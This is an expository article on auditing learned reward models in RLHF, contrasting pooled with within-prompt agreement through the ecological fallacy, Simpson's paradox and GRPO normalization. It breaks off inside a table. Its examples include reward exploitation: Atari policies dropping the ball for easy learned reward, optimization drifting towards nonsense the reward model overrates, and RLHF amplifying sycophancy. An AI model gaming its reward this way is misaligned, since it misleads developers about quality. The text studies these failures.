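# Aggregate agreement and local disagreement in learned reward functions

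## What is compared when a reward model is said to agree with people?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. After the system acts, it receives a number called the reward, and it gradually shifts towards behaviour that earned more reward. Sometimes a programmer can write down the rule that produces the number, such as one point for winning a chess game. For many useful tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. An engineer could write a rough rule based on the robot's sensors, but the robot would often find behaviour that satisfies the rule and still isn't what the engineer wanted.

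A reward model, or learned reward function, takes the place of the missing rule. It is usually a neural network, and it has learned from human or other judgements to give a numerical score to a response, a step or a whole stretch of behaviour. Having a person score everything the system does is far too expensive when training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and the reward model scored the rest.

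Developers later applied the same idea to chatbots. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and using reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. For mathematics and code, developers can now often skip the reward model, because a program can check the answer. No such program exists for essays or advice, so a reward model still has to supply the reward in open-ended tasks like these, which are the setting of *RRC* (2026).

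Developers usually report a reward model's agreement with people as a percentage or a correlation. Both figures are aggregates, so it matters what the developers added up or averaged.

### Policies, returns and references

The system that the reward trains or steers is called the policy. Formally, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, where the state is the situation at the moment of choice and the action is what the system does next. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. (Many textbooks shrink later rewards by a discount factor before adding them. The plain sum is enough here.)

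For a language model, the state can be a prompt, such as a request for a story, and the action can be the entire response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, uses this setup. In each episode, the policy receives a random customer prompt, writes one response and gets one score. Because the episode ends after that score, return and reward are almost the same.

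*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained policies on nine Atari games. In one of them, Q\*bert, the player hops around covering tiles. The state is the recent content of the screen, the action is one of 18 joystick moves, and the policy chooses about fifteen times a second. The total reward for a minute of play is the sum of roughly a thousand rewards, most of them small or zero.

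An auditor checks a reward model against a standard called the reference reward, which may consist of human ratings, verified correctness, or a game's own score. Ibarz and colleagues picked Atari partly because the games come with a score that they could hide from the policy and use afterwards as the reference. The choice of reference can change the result of the audit. In Montezuma's Revenge, their human annotator marked down clips in which the character died, but the game's score does not penalize deaths. A reward model could match that annotator perfectly and still appear wrong when compared with the score.

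Human ratings are a difficult reference because people disagree. The labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. To test their reward models, Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. An accuracy of about 70% is therefore close to what one labeler would achieve by assuming that another had the same preferences.

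### Training on comparisons

Christiano and colleagues noticed that people find it easier to compare things consistently than to score them consistently, so most reward models learn from choices between two things. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

A statistical model from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects such choices to scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

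$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding five points to every response to the bear prompt, and another fixed amount to every response to a question about taxes, would leave every predicted choice the same. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. Comparisons within prompts therefore provide no information about whether a good bear story should score higher than a good tax answer. Whatever the scores imply about that comes from how the network happens to generalize.

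For games, people compare short video clips. A clip is a segment of a trajectory, the running sequence of states and actions, and the formula uses the summed reward of each segment. With $\tau^1$ and $\tau^2$ for the two segments and $s_t, a_t$ for the state and action at step $t$,

$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-D}}, \qquad D = \sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t) - \sum_t r(s^2_t,a^2_t).$$

Ibarz and colleagues used clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds. (Their reward model took only the screen as input, not the action, which simplifies $r$ but doesn't change the sum.) For a single clip, a reward model that places a point on step 3 fits the person's choice as well as one that places it on step 20. Clips cut at other moments may separate the two models, but the label on this clip does not. There was a good reason to use clips anyway. Christiano and colleagues also tried single frames on their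 simulated robots and would have needed many more comparisons for the same result, and they found that raters needed a while to work out what was happening in a very short clip. But using clips means that the training data already involve a sum over time before anyone audits the reward model.

### Putting the score to work

The simplest use is best-of-n selection: draw $n$ responses to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score,

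$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i=1,\dots,n} r(x,y_i).$$

The language model itself does not change. The benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models this way with $n=16$.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, Ouyang and colleagues also penalized the policy for diverging from the model it started as.

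Developers also use reward models to filter training data. In rejection sampling, as Malik and colleagues describe it, a reward model ranks responses that a language model has already written, and the good ones are used for further training. If the developer keeps the best response to each prompt, bear stories are compared only with other bear stories. Applying one cut-off to the whole collection also compares bear stories with tax answers, so which responses are kept depends partly on the part of the score that training on within-prompt pairs left undetermined.

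### The figures in an audit

Audits of reward models report a handful of figures, and each involves a different kind of adding up.

| Figure | What it compares | What it sums or averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | The order of two responses, according to the reward model and the reference; the figure is the share of pairs on which they match | Prompts, and the people who judged the pairs |
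| Correlation of scores | Learned and reference scores for all responses in one pool | Prompts and responses together, so differences between prompts count too |
| Correlation of returns | Learned and reference reward, each added up over an episode or a long stretch of one | Time steps |
| Agreement of model rankings | The order in which the reward model and people place whole AI systems | Prompts, people, and all the responses of each system |
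| Agreement on a composite score | Totals that combine several qualities | Features, such as insight or formatting |

How closely a reward model appears to agree with people can depend on the measure used, even on the same data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors read answers from two anonymous systems and vote for one. The votes came from 6,120 people and covered 20 systems. A reward model called Athene-RM-70B matched the human vote on 66.6% of pairs, excluding ties. When its choices were used to rank the 20 systems, the rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation of win rates taken one system at a time, a measure coarser than the pairwise figure but finer than the ranking, was 0.81.

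The two results are consistent because each system took part in about 1,600 comparisons, and mistakes on single pairs largely cancel over that many. But a reader who saw only the 0.93 would think Athene-RM-70B was a nearly perfect judge, when it gets a third of its choices wrong on a task where random guessing would get half wrong.

Summing reward over time has a similar effect. Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned reward against game score twice, once with both summed over 25 steps and once over 1,000. In Q\*bert, the reward model trained on human choices missed fine distinctions over 25 steps, such as whether the player had covered one tile or two, but its summed reward agreed well with the score over 1,000 steps.

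A reward function often adds several features into a single score. *O-Researcher* (2026) describes a system for writing research reports, trained with a language model as judge. The judge grades each report for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. The designers then combine that grade with terms for tool use and correct formatting into a single number between 0 and 1. Two reports can get the same number, one for its insight and the other for its tidy formatting, and checking only the total would not reveal the difference.

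Benchmarks also average over kinds of task. In five of the six domains of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, the reward model must find the one correct response among four. The sixth, on questions with many right answers, has its own scoring. The headline score is the plain average of the six. The best model in their results averaged 84.1, with 98.4 on recognizing answers that stay on topic and 66.3 on precise instructions such as avoiding a certain letter. The 66.3 is the relevant score for a developer who wants a policy to follow precise instructions.

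### Aggregate agreement, local agreement, local incentive

Aggregate agreement is computed on sums, averages, or scores pooled over many prompts, steps or people. Local agreement is computed on comparisons between options available to a policy, such as two responses to one prompt or two actions in one state.

Pairwise accuracy combines local and aggregate agreement. Each pair belongs to one prompt, but the reported percentage is an average over thousands of prompts. The pairs may also differ from those a reward model has to judge in use. On Chatbot Arena the two answers come from different systems, whereas best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning compare attempts by the same policy, which probably resemble each other more. A second test by Frick and colleagues is closer to this use. They drew 32 responses to each prompt from a single language model and checked every one automatically,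 with unit tests for code and answer matching elsewhere. Given one right and one wrong response from such a set, Athene-RM-70B scored the right one higher 69% of the time on average. Its accuracy was 79% on competition mathematics and 59% on graduate-level science questions.

Even when the right pair is compared, ordering it wrongly may not harm training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) objects that accuracy counts all wrong orderings as equally harmful, when some are harmless or even helpful.

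A local incentive is what a reward function makes more attractive among the options available at one point of choice. It is a property of the learned reward alone, so an auditor can describe it before choosing a reference. In the Atari experiments on Pong and Breakout, the human annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. Ibarz and colleagues found that dropping the ball sometimes led to more learned reward than chasing it, because play then restarted and offered an easy hit. In those cases, the local incentive was to let the ball drop, even though chasing it was better for the game's score. The extra reward came several steps after the choice, so a local incentive can depend on much later rewards.

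A high aggregate figure does not establish that a reward model agrees with people on the choices a policy will face. A relationship in pooled data can vanish or reverse inside every group (Simpson's paradox), and inferring the behaviour of individuals from group averages is a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. A good benchmark score also does not guarantee a good policy after training. Judging whether a reported agreement is relevant to a policy requires knowing which differences in score an optimizer acts on, and how much of the agreement comes from those differences.

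## How can two sets of scores agree overall and disagree inside every group?

Social scientists met this problem long before reward models existed. They often had averages for districts or states but no records of individuals, so they correlated the averages and drew conclusions about individuals. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson used the 1930 US census to show how badly wrong those conclusions could be. The census covered 97 million people aged ten and over, and Robinson used its tables to compute the same correlation twice, first across individuals and then across the percentages for each area.

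| Correlation between | Individuals | States | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black and being illiterate | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born and being illiterate | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

On race, the figures at least have the same sign, although the regional one is more than four times the individual one. On birthplace, the sign flips. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, against 3% of people born in the country, and yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. The reason is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. (Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data, and that the −0.526 should be about −0.46. The sign still flips.)

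This mistake is called the ecological fallacy. Robinson made it famous but wasn't the first to notice it. *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011) quotes Hubert and Wainer, who point to a 1939 article by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike and credit the name to Selvin in 1958.

Area percentages can mislead because they don't show how much two groups overlap. Suppose a town of 100 people has 10 immigrants and 10 people who can't read. Both percentages are 10% whether all of the immigrants can't read or all of them can. A correlation across towns uses only those percentages, so it would be the same in both cases.

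Some audit figures are ecological correlations in this sense. In the ranking comparison by Frick and colleagues, each point was a whole AI system, so inferring from Athene-RM-70B's high rank correlation that it makes good individual choices would repeat the mistake Robinson described. A correlation of returns carries the same risk, because each return combines many time steps, just as Robinson's group figures combined many people.

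In a correlation over all responses in a pool, each point is one response, so it is what Robinson called an individual correlation, the kind he wanted researchers to use. But it is still the wrong figure for a policy choosing among responses to one prompt. People and the reward model may both give a response a high score mainly because the prompt was easy, and the policy can't choose the prompt.

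### Simpson's patients

In 1951, a year after Robinson's paper, the statistician Edward Simpson published a short article on how to interpret tables of counts. One of the examples was a made-up medical trial with 52 patients, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) reproduces:

| Patients who recovered | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
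| Women | 12 of 27 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

Treated patients did better than untreated patients among both men and women, but no better overall. Women recovered less often than men with or without the treatment, and they made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated. The higher share of women in the treated group exactly cancelled the benefit of the treatment in the overall comparison.

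People now usually take Simpson's paradox to mean a full reversal. In *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, Nickerson and Brown (2019) point out that Simpson's own example is a weaker form, with an association in each subgroup but none overall. Their example of a full reversal uses real data on kidney stones. Removing stones through a small puncture succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%, but open surgery did better on both large stones (73% against 69%) and small ones (93% against 87%). Surgeons had mostly used open surgery for large stones, which are harder to treat.

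Simpson's paradox is an arithmetical fact that can occur even in complete data, whereas the ecological fallacy is an error of inference made by someone who has only group figures. The paradox also requires the things being compared to contain different proportions of each subgroup. If the ratio of treated to untreated patients were the same among men as among women, a higher recovery rate for treated patients in both groups would guarantee a higher rate for them overall.

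Suppose reward model P orders 90% of easy pairs and 60% of hard pairs correctly, and reward model Q orders 85% and 55% correctly. If both are tested on the same pairs, P scores higher whatever the mix of easy and hard pairs. But if P's developer uses a test set with 80% hard pairs and Q's developer uses one with 20%, P scores 66% and Q scores 79%. Benchmark results can therefore reverse in this way when developers test on their own data, but not when both models are tested on the same set.

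It is hard to say how often reversals happen in practice. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, cite a simulation in which 1.67% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal, and they suspect that researchers overlook many real cases. Reward-model scores aren't random tables, so that figure is of little use here. Their example of speed and accuracy is a better parallel. People who answer test questions faster tend to be more accurate, but any one person who speeds up becomes less accurate. Prompts correspond to the people in that example, and the responses to a prompt correspond to one person's attempts.

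### Splitting the covariance

The same algebra covers all of these cases. Let $H$ be the reference score of a response, $M$ its score from the reward model, and $g$ the prompt that it answers. Write $\bar H$ for the mean reference score over the whole pool and $\bar H_g$ for the mean over the responses to prompt $g$. The distance of any score from the overall mean then splits into a part that belongs to the prompt and a part that belongs to the response:

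$$H-\bar H = (\bar H_g-\bar H) + (H-\bar H_g).$$

The same goes for $M$. The covariance of $H$ and $M$ is the average of $(H-\bar H)(M-\bar M)$, and substituting the split version of each distance gives four products. Two of them multiply a prompt part by a response part. These average to zero, because the prompt part is constant for all responses to one prompt, while the response parts for that prompt add up to zero. The two remaining products give the law of total covariance:

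$$\operatorname{Cov}(H,M) = \operatorname{Cov}(\bar H_g,\bar M_g) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(H,M\mid g)\big].$$

The term with the prompt means is the covariance between prompts, and the other term is the average covariance within them. Replacing $M$ by $H$ splits the variance of the reference scores in the same way. The share of this variance that lies between prompts is $b_H$, and the corresponding share for the model's scores is $b_M$.

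A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the prompt means is $\sqrt{b_H}$ times the overall standard deviation for the reference, and $\sqrt{b_M}$ times for the model. Within prompts, the factors are $\sqrt{1-b_H}$ and $\sqrt{1-b_M}$. Dividing through gives

$$r_{\text{all}} = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{b_H\,b_M} \;+\; r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-b_H)(1-b_M)}.$$

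Here $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation of the prompt means, with each prompt weighted by its number of responses, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the within-prompt correlation, calculated after subtracting each prompt's mean from both sets of scores. Robinson gave the same equation with areas in place of prompts, solved for the correlation between areas, which he called the ecological correlation. He used it to show that the ecological correlation can equal the individual correlation, measured across the whole population, only if the correlation within areas is at least as strong as the individual correlation. He thought this practically never happened.

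The two square roots are weights, and they add up to 1 when the two shares are equal. If 80% of the variance in each set of scores lies between prompts, the between-prompt correlation gets a weight of 0.8 and the within-prompt correlation gets 0.2. An overall correlation of 0.6 is then compatible with any within-prompt correlation, from −1 (if the between-prompt correlation is 1) to +1 (if it is 0.5). *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports similar shares, 81% for a set of reference scores and 74% for a language model acting as judge.

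The within-prompt correlation still pools all the prompts, so it can describe some of them poorly. In Robinson's data, the correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.203 for the whole country, but only about 0.01 when calculated from his table for New England.

### Four responses

A small example shows how far apart the two parts can be. Two prompts, A and B, have two responses each.

| Response | Reference score | Model score | Prompt mean, both scores | Reference minus mean | Model minus mean |
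|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 8 | 10 | 9 | −1 | +1 |
| A2 | 10 | 8 | 9 | +1 | −1 |
| B1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| B2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

Both sets of scores have an overall mean of 5. The reference scores differ from it by 3, 5, −5 and −3, so their variance is (9 + 25 + 25 + 9)/4 = 17. The model's scores are the same four numbers in a different order, so their variance is also 17. The product of each pair of deviations is 15, so the covariance is 15 and the overall correlation is 15/17, or about 0.88, which most developers would be pleased with.

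Now split the covariance. The prompt means are 9 and 1 on both scales, each 4 away from the overall mean, which gives a covariance of 16 between prompts. Within prompts, every response that is one point above its mean on one scale is one point below it on the other, which gives −1. The shares $b_H$ and $b_M$ are both 16/17, and the formula becomes

$$r_{\text{all}} = 1\cdot\frac{16}{17} + (-1)\cdot\frac{1}{17} = \frac{15}{17}.$$

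For each prompt, the reward model gives a higher score to the worse response. Best-of-n selection with $n=2$ would keep A1 and B1, whose reference scores average 4, while choosing at random would average 5.

The 0.88 depends heavily on which prompts are in the audit, even when the reward model makes the same two mistakes. If the prompt means were 20 points apart instead of 8, with everything else unchanged, the overall correlation would rise to 99/101, or 0.98. If they were 2 points apart, it would fall to zero.

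This is a full Simpson reversal, with scores in place of counts, and it's more extreme than an auditor should expect from a usable reward model. A reward model that orders 70% of within-prompt pairs correctly can't be wrong on every prompt. More likely, the correlation within prompts is positive but much weaker than the overall correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "amalgamation paradox" for cases like this, where the overall association is stronger (or weaker) than the association in every subgroup.

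### Drawing the groups differently

Suppose that one AI system wrote A1 and B1, and another wrote A2 and B2. Grouping the same four responses by system instead of by prompt reverses the pattern. The systems average 4 and 6 on the reference but 6 and 4 on the reward model, so the correlation between systems is −1. Within each system it is +1, because the reward model correctly scores the answer to prompt A above the answer to prompt B. The total covariance is still 15, but it now consists of −1 between groups and 16 within them.

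Geographers call this dependence on boundaries the modifiable areal unit problem. Redrawing borders can change a correlation even if the areas stay about the same size, and so can merging small areas into larger ones. In Robinson's figures, merging states into regions raises the correlation between race and illiteracy from 0.773 to 0.946. Gehlke and Biehl had reported the same tendency in 1934. Robinson explained it by how the variance is divided. When areas merge, less of the total variance lies between them, which tends to raise the correlation of their averages. The correlation inside areas also rises, which tends to lower the correlation of the averages, but this effect is smaller.

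Reward audits over time have nearly the same problem. Ibarz and colleagues used windows of 25 and 1,000 steps, and nothing about Q\*bert makes either one the natural choice. Prompts are less arbitrary than counties, because best-of-n selection chooses among responses to one prompt, so an auditor should group by prompt. Groupings by topic or difficulty are up to the auditor, and choosing good ones is part of designing the audit.

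The opposite error to the ecological fallacy is to infer the behaviour of groups from that of individuals. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes how, after decades of warnings about Robinson's result, many epidemiologists came to regard individual-level associations as inherently closer to the truth. They aren't when the question is about groups. Someone who knew only that immigrants in 1930 were less literate than other Americans would have wrongly predicted more illiteracy in states with more immigrants.

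An auditor would make the same mistake by concluding from Athene-RM-70B's errors on single pairs that it can't rank AI systems. In the four-response example, the reward model gets two orderings wrong but still correctly identifies prompt A as having the better answers. That would help a developer who uses the scores to select across prompts, the use that *Poolwise* (2026) examines.

### When an intervention breaks the link

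All of these problems arise from how someone groups or sums a fixed set of data, but medicine has another that regrouping can't fix. Researchers running drug trials often can't wait years to count deaths, so they use a surrogate, something they can measure sooner that correlates with the outcome they care about. Ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat, were a surrogate for death from heart disease because patients who had more of them died more often. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* reports that a drug won approval because it reduced arrhythmias, and that later trials found it significantly increased cardiac deaths.

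In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. A strong correlation between surrogate and outcome doesn't rule this out. According to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), neither does knowing that improving the surrogate causes better outcomes on average.

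For a reward model, the learned score is the surrogate, the reference reward is the outcome, and the treatment is whatever pushes the score up, such as best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. VanderWeele's three warning questions, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarizes, carry over well:

- Could the treatment do harm that bypasses the surrogate? Training might raise scores by making answers longer while the padding makes them worse.
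- Could something else be responsible for the correlation between surrogate and outcome? Prompt difficulty can do this, by moving the reference and model scores together.
- Could the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it? Training might raise scores mainly on prompts where the score has little to do with quality.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together exclude the paradox. A higher surrogate must go with a better outcome, the treatment must not lower the surrogate anywhere in its distribution, and treated patients must do at least as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate value. An ordinary audit addresses the first condition, and training usually meets the second by raising the score. The third is harder to check. It requires responses from the trained policy to be at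 least as good as equally scored responses from before training, and an audit that contains only the earlier responses provides no evidence about that.

The medical analogy is too optimistic in one respect. A drug is a fixed treatment that nobody designed to exploit the surrogate, but an optimizer will use anything that raises the score, including the reward model's mistakes. However, a developer can have people rate new responses from the trained policy within days, while a drug company may wait years to observe its outcome.

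## Which part of the agreement does an optimizer use?

Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning compare responses to the same prompt, so they use only the within-prompt part of the agreement. The between-prompt part can account for most of a pooled correlation without affecting what a policy learns. A short calculation shows this exactly for weak optimization. The effects of strong optimization are harder to predict because the policy moves towards responses that were rare or absent in the audit data.

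### Adding points to a whole prompt

Suppose a developer adds an amount $f(x)$, which depends only on the prompt $x$, to the reward model's score for every response. Best-of-n selection still picks the same response to each prompt, because the scores of all candidates for that prompt change by the same amount.

The same is true of reinforcement learning in its usual form for language models, which maximizes the learned reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If training could set the probabilities for each prompt freely, the best policy would be

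$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{Z_\lambda(x)}, \qquad Z_\lambda(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}.$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how hard the policy optimizes, and a weaker penalty means a larger $\lambda$. Dividing by $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies both the numerator and $Z_\lambda(x)$ by $e^{\lambda f(x)}$, so the factor cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, states that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

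The pooled correlation, however, can change completely. In the four-response example, subtracting 16 points from both of the reward model's scores for prompt A changes the correlation from 0.88 to −1 without changing which response the model prefers for either prompt. A reward model that copies the reference exactly, except that it scores every response to prompt A 16 points too low, would pick the better response every time, even though its pooled correlation would be −0.88.

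A large offset can make training unstable even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as *Direct Preference Optimization* points out. Reinforcement learning estimates the direction of each update from a sample of responses, and a large offset makes that estimate noisier. Practical algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the reward.

### The slope at the start

As before, let $H$ be the reference score of a response, $M$ its score from the reward model, and $g$ its prompt. After reweighting, the mean reference reward on one prompt is

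$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda[H \mid g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[H e^{\lambda M} \mid g]}{\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\lambda M} \mid g]},$$

where the subscript gives the policy that wrote the responses. Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[H \mid g] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[HM \mid g] - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[H \mid g]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[M \mid g] = \operatorname{Cov}_\lambda(H, M \mid g).$$

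At $\lambda = 0$ the policy is still the starting policy, so an auditor can measure this covariance on its ordinary responses. Averaging over prompts gives the central result:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[H]\,\Big|_{\lambda=0} = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(H, M \mid g)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the within-prompt term from the law of total covariance. The between-prompt term, $\operatorname{Cov}(\bar H_g, \bar M_g)$, is absent because training changes the responses but not how often each prompt comes up. If the optimizer could also reweight the prompts, the same calculation would give the total covariance.

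Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a more general version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, in which $H$ can be any bounded measure of behaviour. They were interested in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They showed that weak enough optimization increases a behaviour if its average within-prompt covariance with the learned reward is positive.

In the notation of the previous section, with $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_M$ for the overall standard deviations, the slope equals

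$$r_{\text{within}}\;\sigma_H\,\sigma_M\sqrt{(1-b_H)(1-b_M)}.$$

The slope can be small because the reward model orders responses badly or because the responses to each prompt hardly differ. In the second case, even a perfect reward model would give a small slope. The slope is also an average across prompts, so it can be positive even when results get worse on many of them.

In the four-response example, the slope is −1. The reward model scores A1 two points above A2, so at $\lambda = 1$ the odds of A1 rise from even to $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. The mean reference reward falls from 9 to 8.24 on prompt A and from 1 to 0.24 on prompt B, so the overall mean falls from 5 to about 4.24. But the mean learned reward rises from 5 to 5.76, so a developer who watched only that figure would think training was going well.

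The exact curve is $5 - \tanh\lambda$, which approaches the best-of-2 figure of 4 as $\lambda$ grows. Perfect choice would give 6.

The derivation treats each prompt separately, which real training doesn't. All prompts share one network, so an update on a tax question can also change the bear stories. Shapira and colleagues call their version idealized for this reason, although standard algorithms aim to approximate it. Best-of-n selection needs no such assumption, since nothing about the network changes. For that case they show that the mean of $H$ on a prompt changes by exactly

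$$n \operatorname{Cov}_0\big(H,\, U^{\,n-1} \mid g\big),$$

where $U$ is the share of the policy's responses to that prompt that score no higher than the given one. (This assumes that ties are negligible.) With $n = 2$, the gain is twice the within-prompt covariance between the reference score and the response's rank. The prompt means play no part here either.

### Group-normalized methods

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, makes the comparison within prompts explicit. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and the reward model or an automatic checker scores them. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response,

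$$A_i = \frac{M_i - \operatorname{mean}(M_1, \dots, M_G)}{\operatorname{std}(M_1, \dots, M_G)},$$

and makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Subtracting the mean removes any prompt offset, and it is uncontroversial. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for right-or-wrong rewards the size of the update then depends on how much the group disagrees. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are right, the update is the difference between the average direction that favours right responses and the average direction that favours wrong ones, multiplied by

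$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

In a group of eight, this factor is 0.5 when four responses are right, 0.33 when one is, and zero when all are right or all are wrong. Using recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Those groups contribute nothing to the reward part of the update. But in a pooled audit, the prompts the policy always gets right and the ones it never gets right are the furthest apart in success rate, so they can add a lot of agreement between prompts if the reward model can tell easy problems from hard ones.

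Dividing by the standard deviation is more contentious. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division biases training towards questions that are too easy or too hard, where nearly all the responses get the same reward. Its algorithm, Dr. GRPO, drops the division. Bay and Yearick calculate that this squares the factor in the update, so a group with one right response out of eight gets 44% of the weight of an evenly split group, compared with 66% under GRPO.

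Reward models make the problem worse because their scores are continuous and noisy. Suppose that seven responses score 7.00 and the eighth scores 7.01. A calculation in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) implies an advantage of 2.47 for the eighth response and −0.35 for each of the others. The advantages would be the same if the eighth response were the only correct one. If a difference of 0.01 is within the reward model's noise, it is random which response gets the advantage of 2.47.

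Dividing by the spread gives a prompt with mostly noise as much weight as one where the responses really differ, without changing the ratio of signal to noise within either prompt. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of the estimated update for each prompt. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward on that prompt, so with the same amount of noise, a hundredth of the variance makes the bound a hundred times as high.

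Some experimental evidence suggests that this matters. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on reward-model scores with and without the division. Dropping it raised the win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a set of creative-writing prompts. On mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference, as the noise explanation predicts. However, the win rates are based on a language model's judgments, and dropping the division also changes the balance between easy and hard prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that noise caused the whole effect.

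Reweighting a policy with scores divided by each prompt's spread also changes which average an auditor should compute. The initial slope of the reference reward is then the average over prompts of $\operatorname{Cov}(H,M \mid g)$ divided by the standard deviation of $M$ on that prompt. Suppose the reference scores have a standard deviation of 1 on each of four prompts. On one prompt, the learned scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.5 with the reference. On the other three, they have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.5. Without the division, the slope is the average covariance, (5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5)/4, or about 0.88, so the reference reward rises at first. With the division, the slope is (0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5)/4, or −0.25, so it falls.

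| Method | Changes to one prompt's scores that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | Any change that keeps the responses in the same order |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, at its optimum | Adding the same amount to every score |
| GRPO with the division | Adding the same amount to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number |

None of these methods is affected by whether the reward model scores prompt A above prompt B.

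### When the policy moves far from the audit data

The derivative at strength $\lambda$ is $\operatorname{Cov}_\lambda(H,M \mid g)$, the covariance among responses from the policy at that strength. The audit measured $\operatorname{Cov}_0$, the covariance before optimization. The two are close when the policy has changed only slightly, but they can have opposite signs when it has been heavily optimized.

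In a simple example, a prompt has three possible responses. The starting policy produces a mediocre answer (reference score 4, learned score 0) or a good one (reference 6, learned 1) with equal probability, except that one time in 1,000 it produces nonsense that the reward model mistakenly scores highly (reference 0, learned 5). The within-prompt correlation is 0.91 and the initial slope is 0.48, which both look excellent.

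| $\lambda$ | Share of responses that are nonsense | Mean reference reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 5.20 |
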